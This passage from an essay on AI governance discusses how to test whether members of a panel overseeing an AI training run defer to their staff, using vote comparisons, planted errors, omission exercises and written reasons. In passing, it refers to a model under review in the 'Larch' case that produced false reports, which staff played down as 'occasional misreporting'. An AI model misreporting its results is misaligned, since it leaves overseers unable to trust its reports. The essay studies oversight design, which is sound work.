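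This test can miss deference if the staff reveal their view early. The Larch briefing called the false reports "occasional misreporting", so a member who read it would have known what the secretariat thought long before reaching the recommendation. The first vote would already reflect the staff's influence, and the second would show no change. Members may also stick to their first vote to seem consistent, even in private. A large shift between votes is therefore better evidence of deference than a small one is of independence.

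### Planted errors

Airport security managers test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. A panel's overseers could put a mistake into a practice briefing, such as a failure rate ten times too low, and see whether anyone checks it against the original report. A panel that catches half of such errors would miss five in a row only 3% of the time, so five planted errors are enough to identify a panel that catches almost none.

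Keyholders can miss an error without deferring to anyone, since experts miss errors too. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues put eight deliberate weaknesses into a scientific paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who noticed two on average. To measure deference, the organisers should give half the keyholders the flawed page under the secretariat's name and the other half the same page under the name of the team opposing the run. If 60% spotted the error in the opponents' page and only 20% in the secretariat's, the keyholders were trusting the name. Thirty readers of each version would be enough to show a difference that large, but telling 40% from 30% would take about 350 of each.

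Staff could cheat on this test by choosing an easy error or warning a few members. Keyholders who know tests happen may also check practice papers more carefully than real ones. Planting errors in the papers for a real vote would avoid this, but the overseers would have to correct every error before the vote. A panel that had caught its staff lying might also stop believing true statements.

Omissions need a separate exercise, because readers can't detect them by reading the briefing more carefully. The overseers could leave the evaluator's doubt out of a practice briefing, as the Larch secretariat did, and count how many members ask for the evaluator's full report. This would show whether members check their sources, even if they all voted the same way.

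### Reasons on paper

Each keyholder could also write a few sentences explaining their vote, and auditors would compare these explanations with the original documents. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge who decides whether to approve certain intelligence activities, must already give written reasons for these decisions. The commissioner says in the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report* that the decisions give Canadians a clearer understanding of the activities and how they are overseen.

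The clearest sign of deference would be a stated reason that mentions only the advice, as when Michigan's commissioners said their lawyers had required them to draw districts they disliked. If a keyholder's reason repeated a mistake found only in the staff's summary, that would show that they had relied on the summary, but not that they would have followed the opposite recommendation. Two auditors who don't know how anyone voted should classify the reasons separately. If half of 60 randomly chosen keyholders gave no reason beyond the advice, the estimate for the public at large would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

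People often settle on a reason after they have made up their minds, so a member who deferred can still write a well-argued page. Some members who understood the evidence may also write badly. And any keyholder could ask an AI model for three paragraphs supporting whatever the secretariat recommended, with page references to the Larch annex. The auditors could ask ten randomly chosen members to explain their reasons aloud, without notes, and then ask what they would have done if the evaluator had found 20 false reports instead of four.
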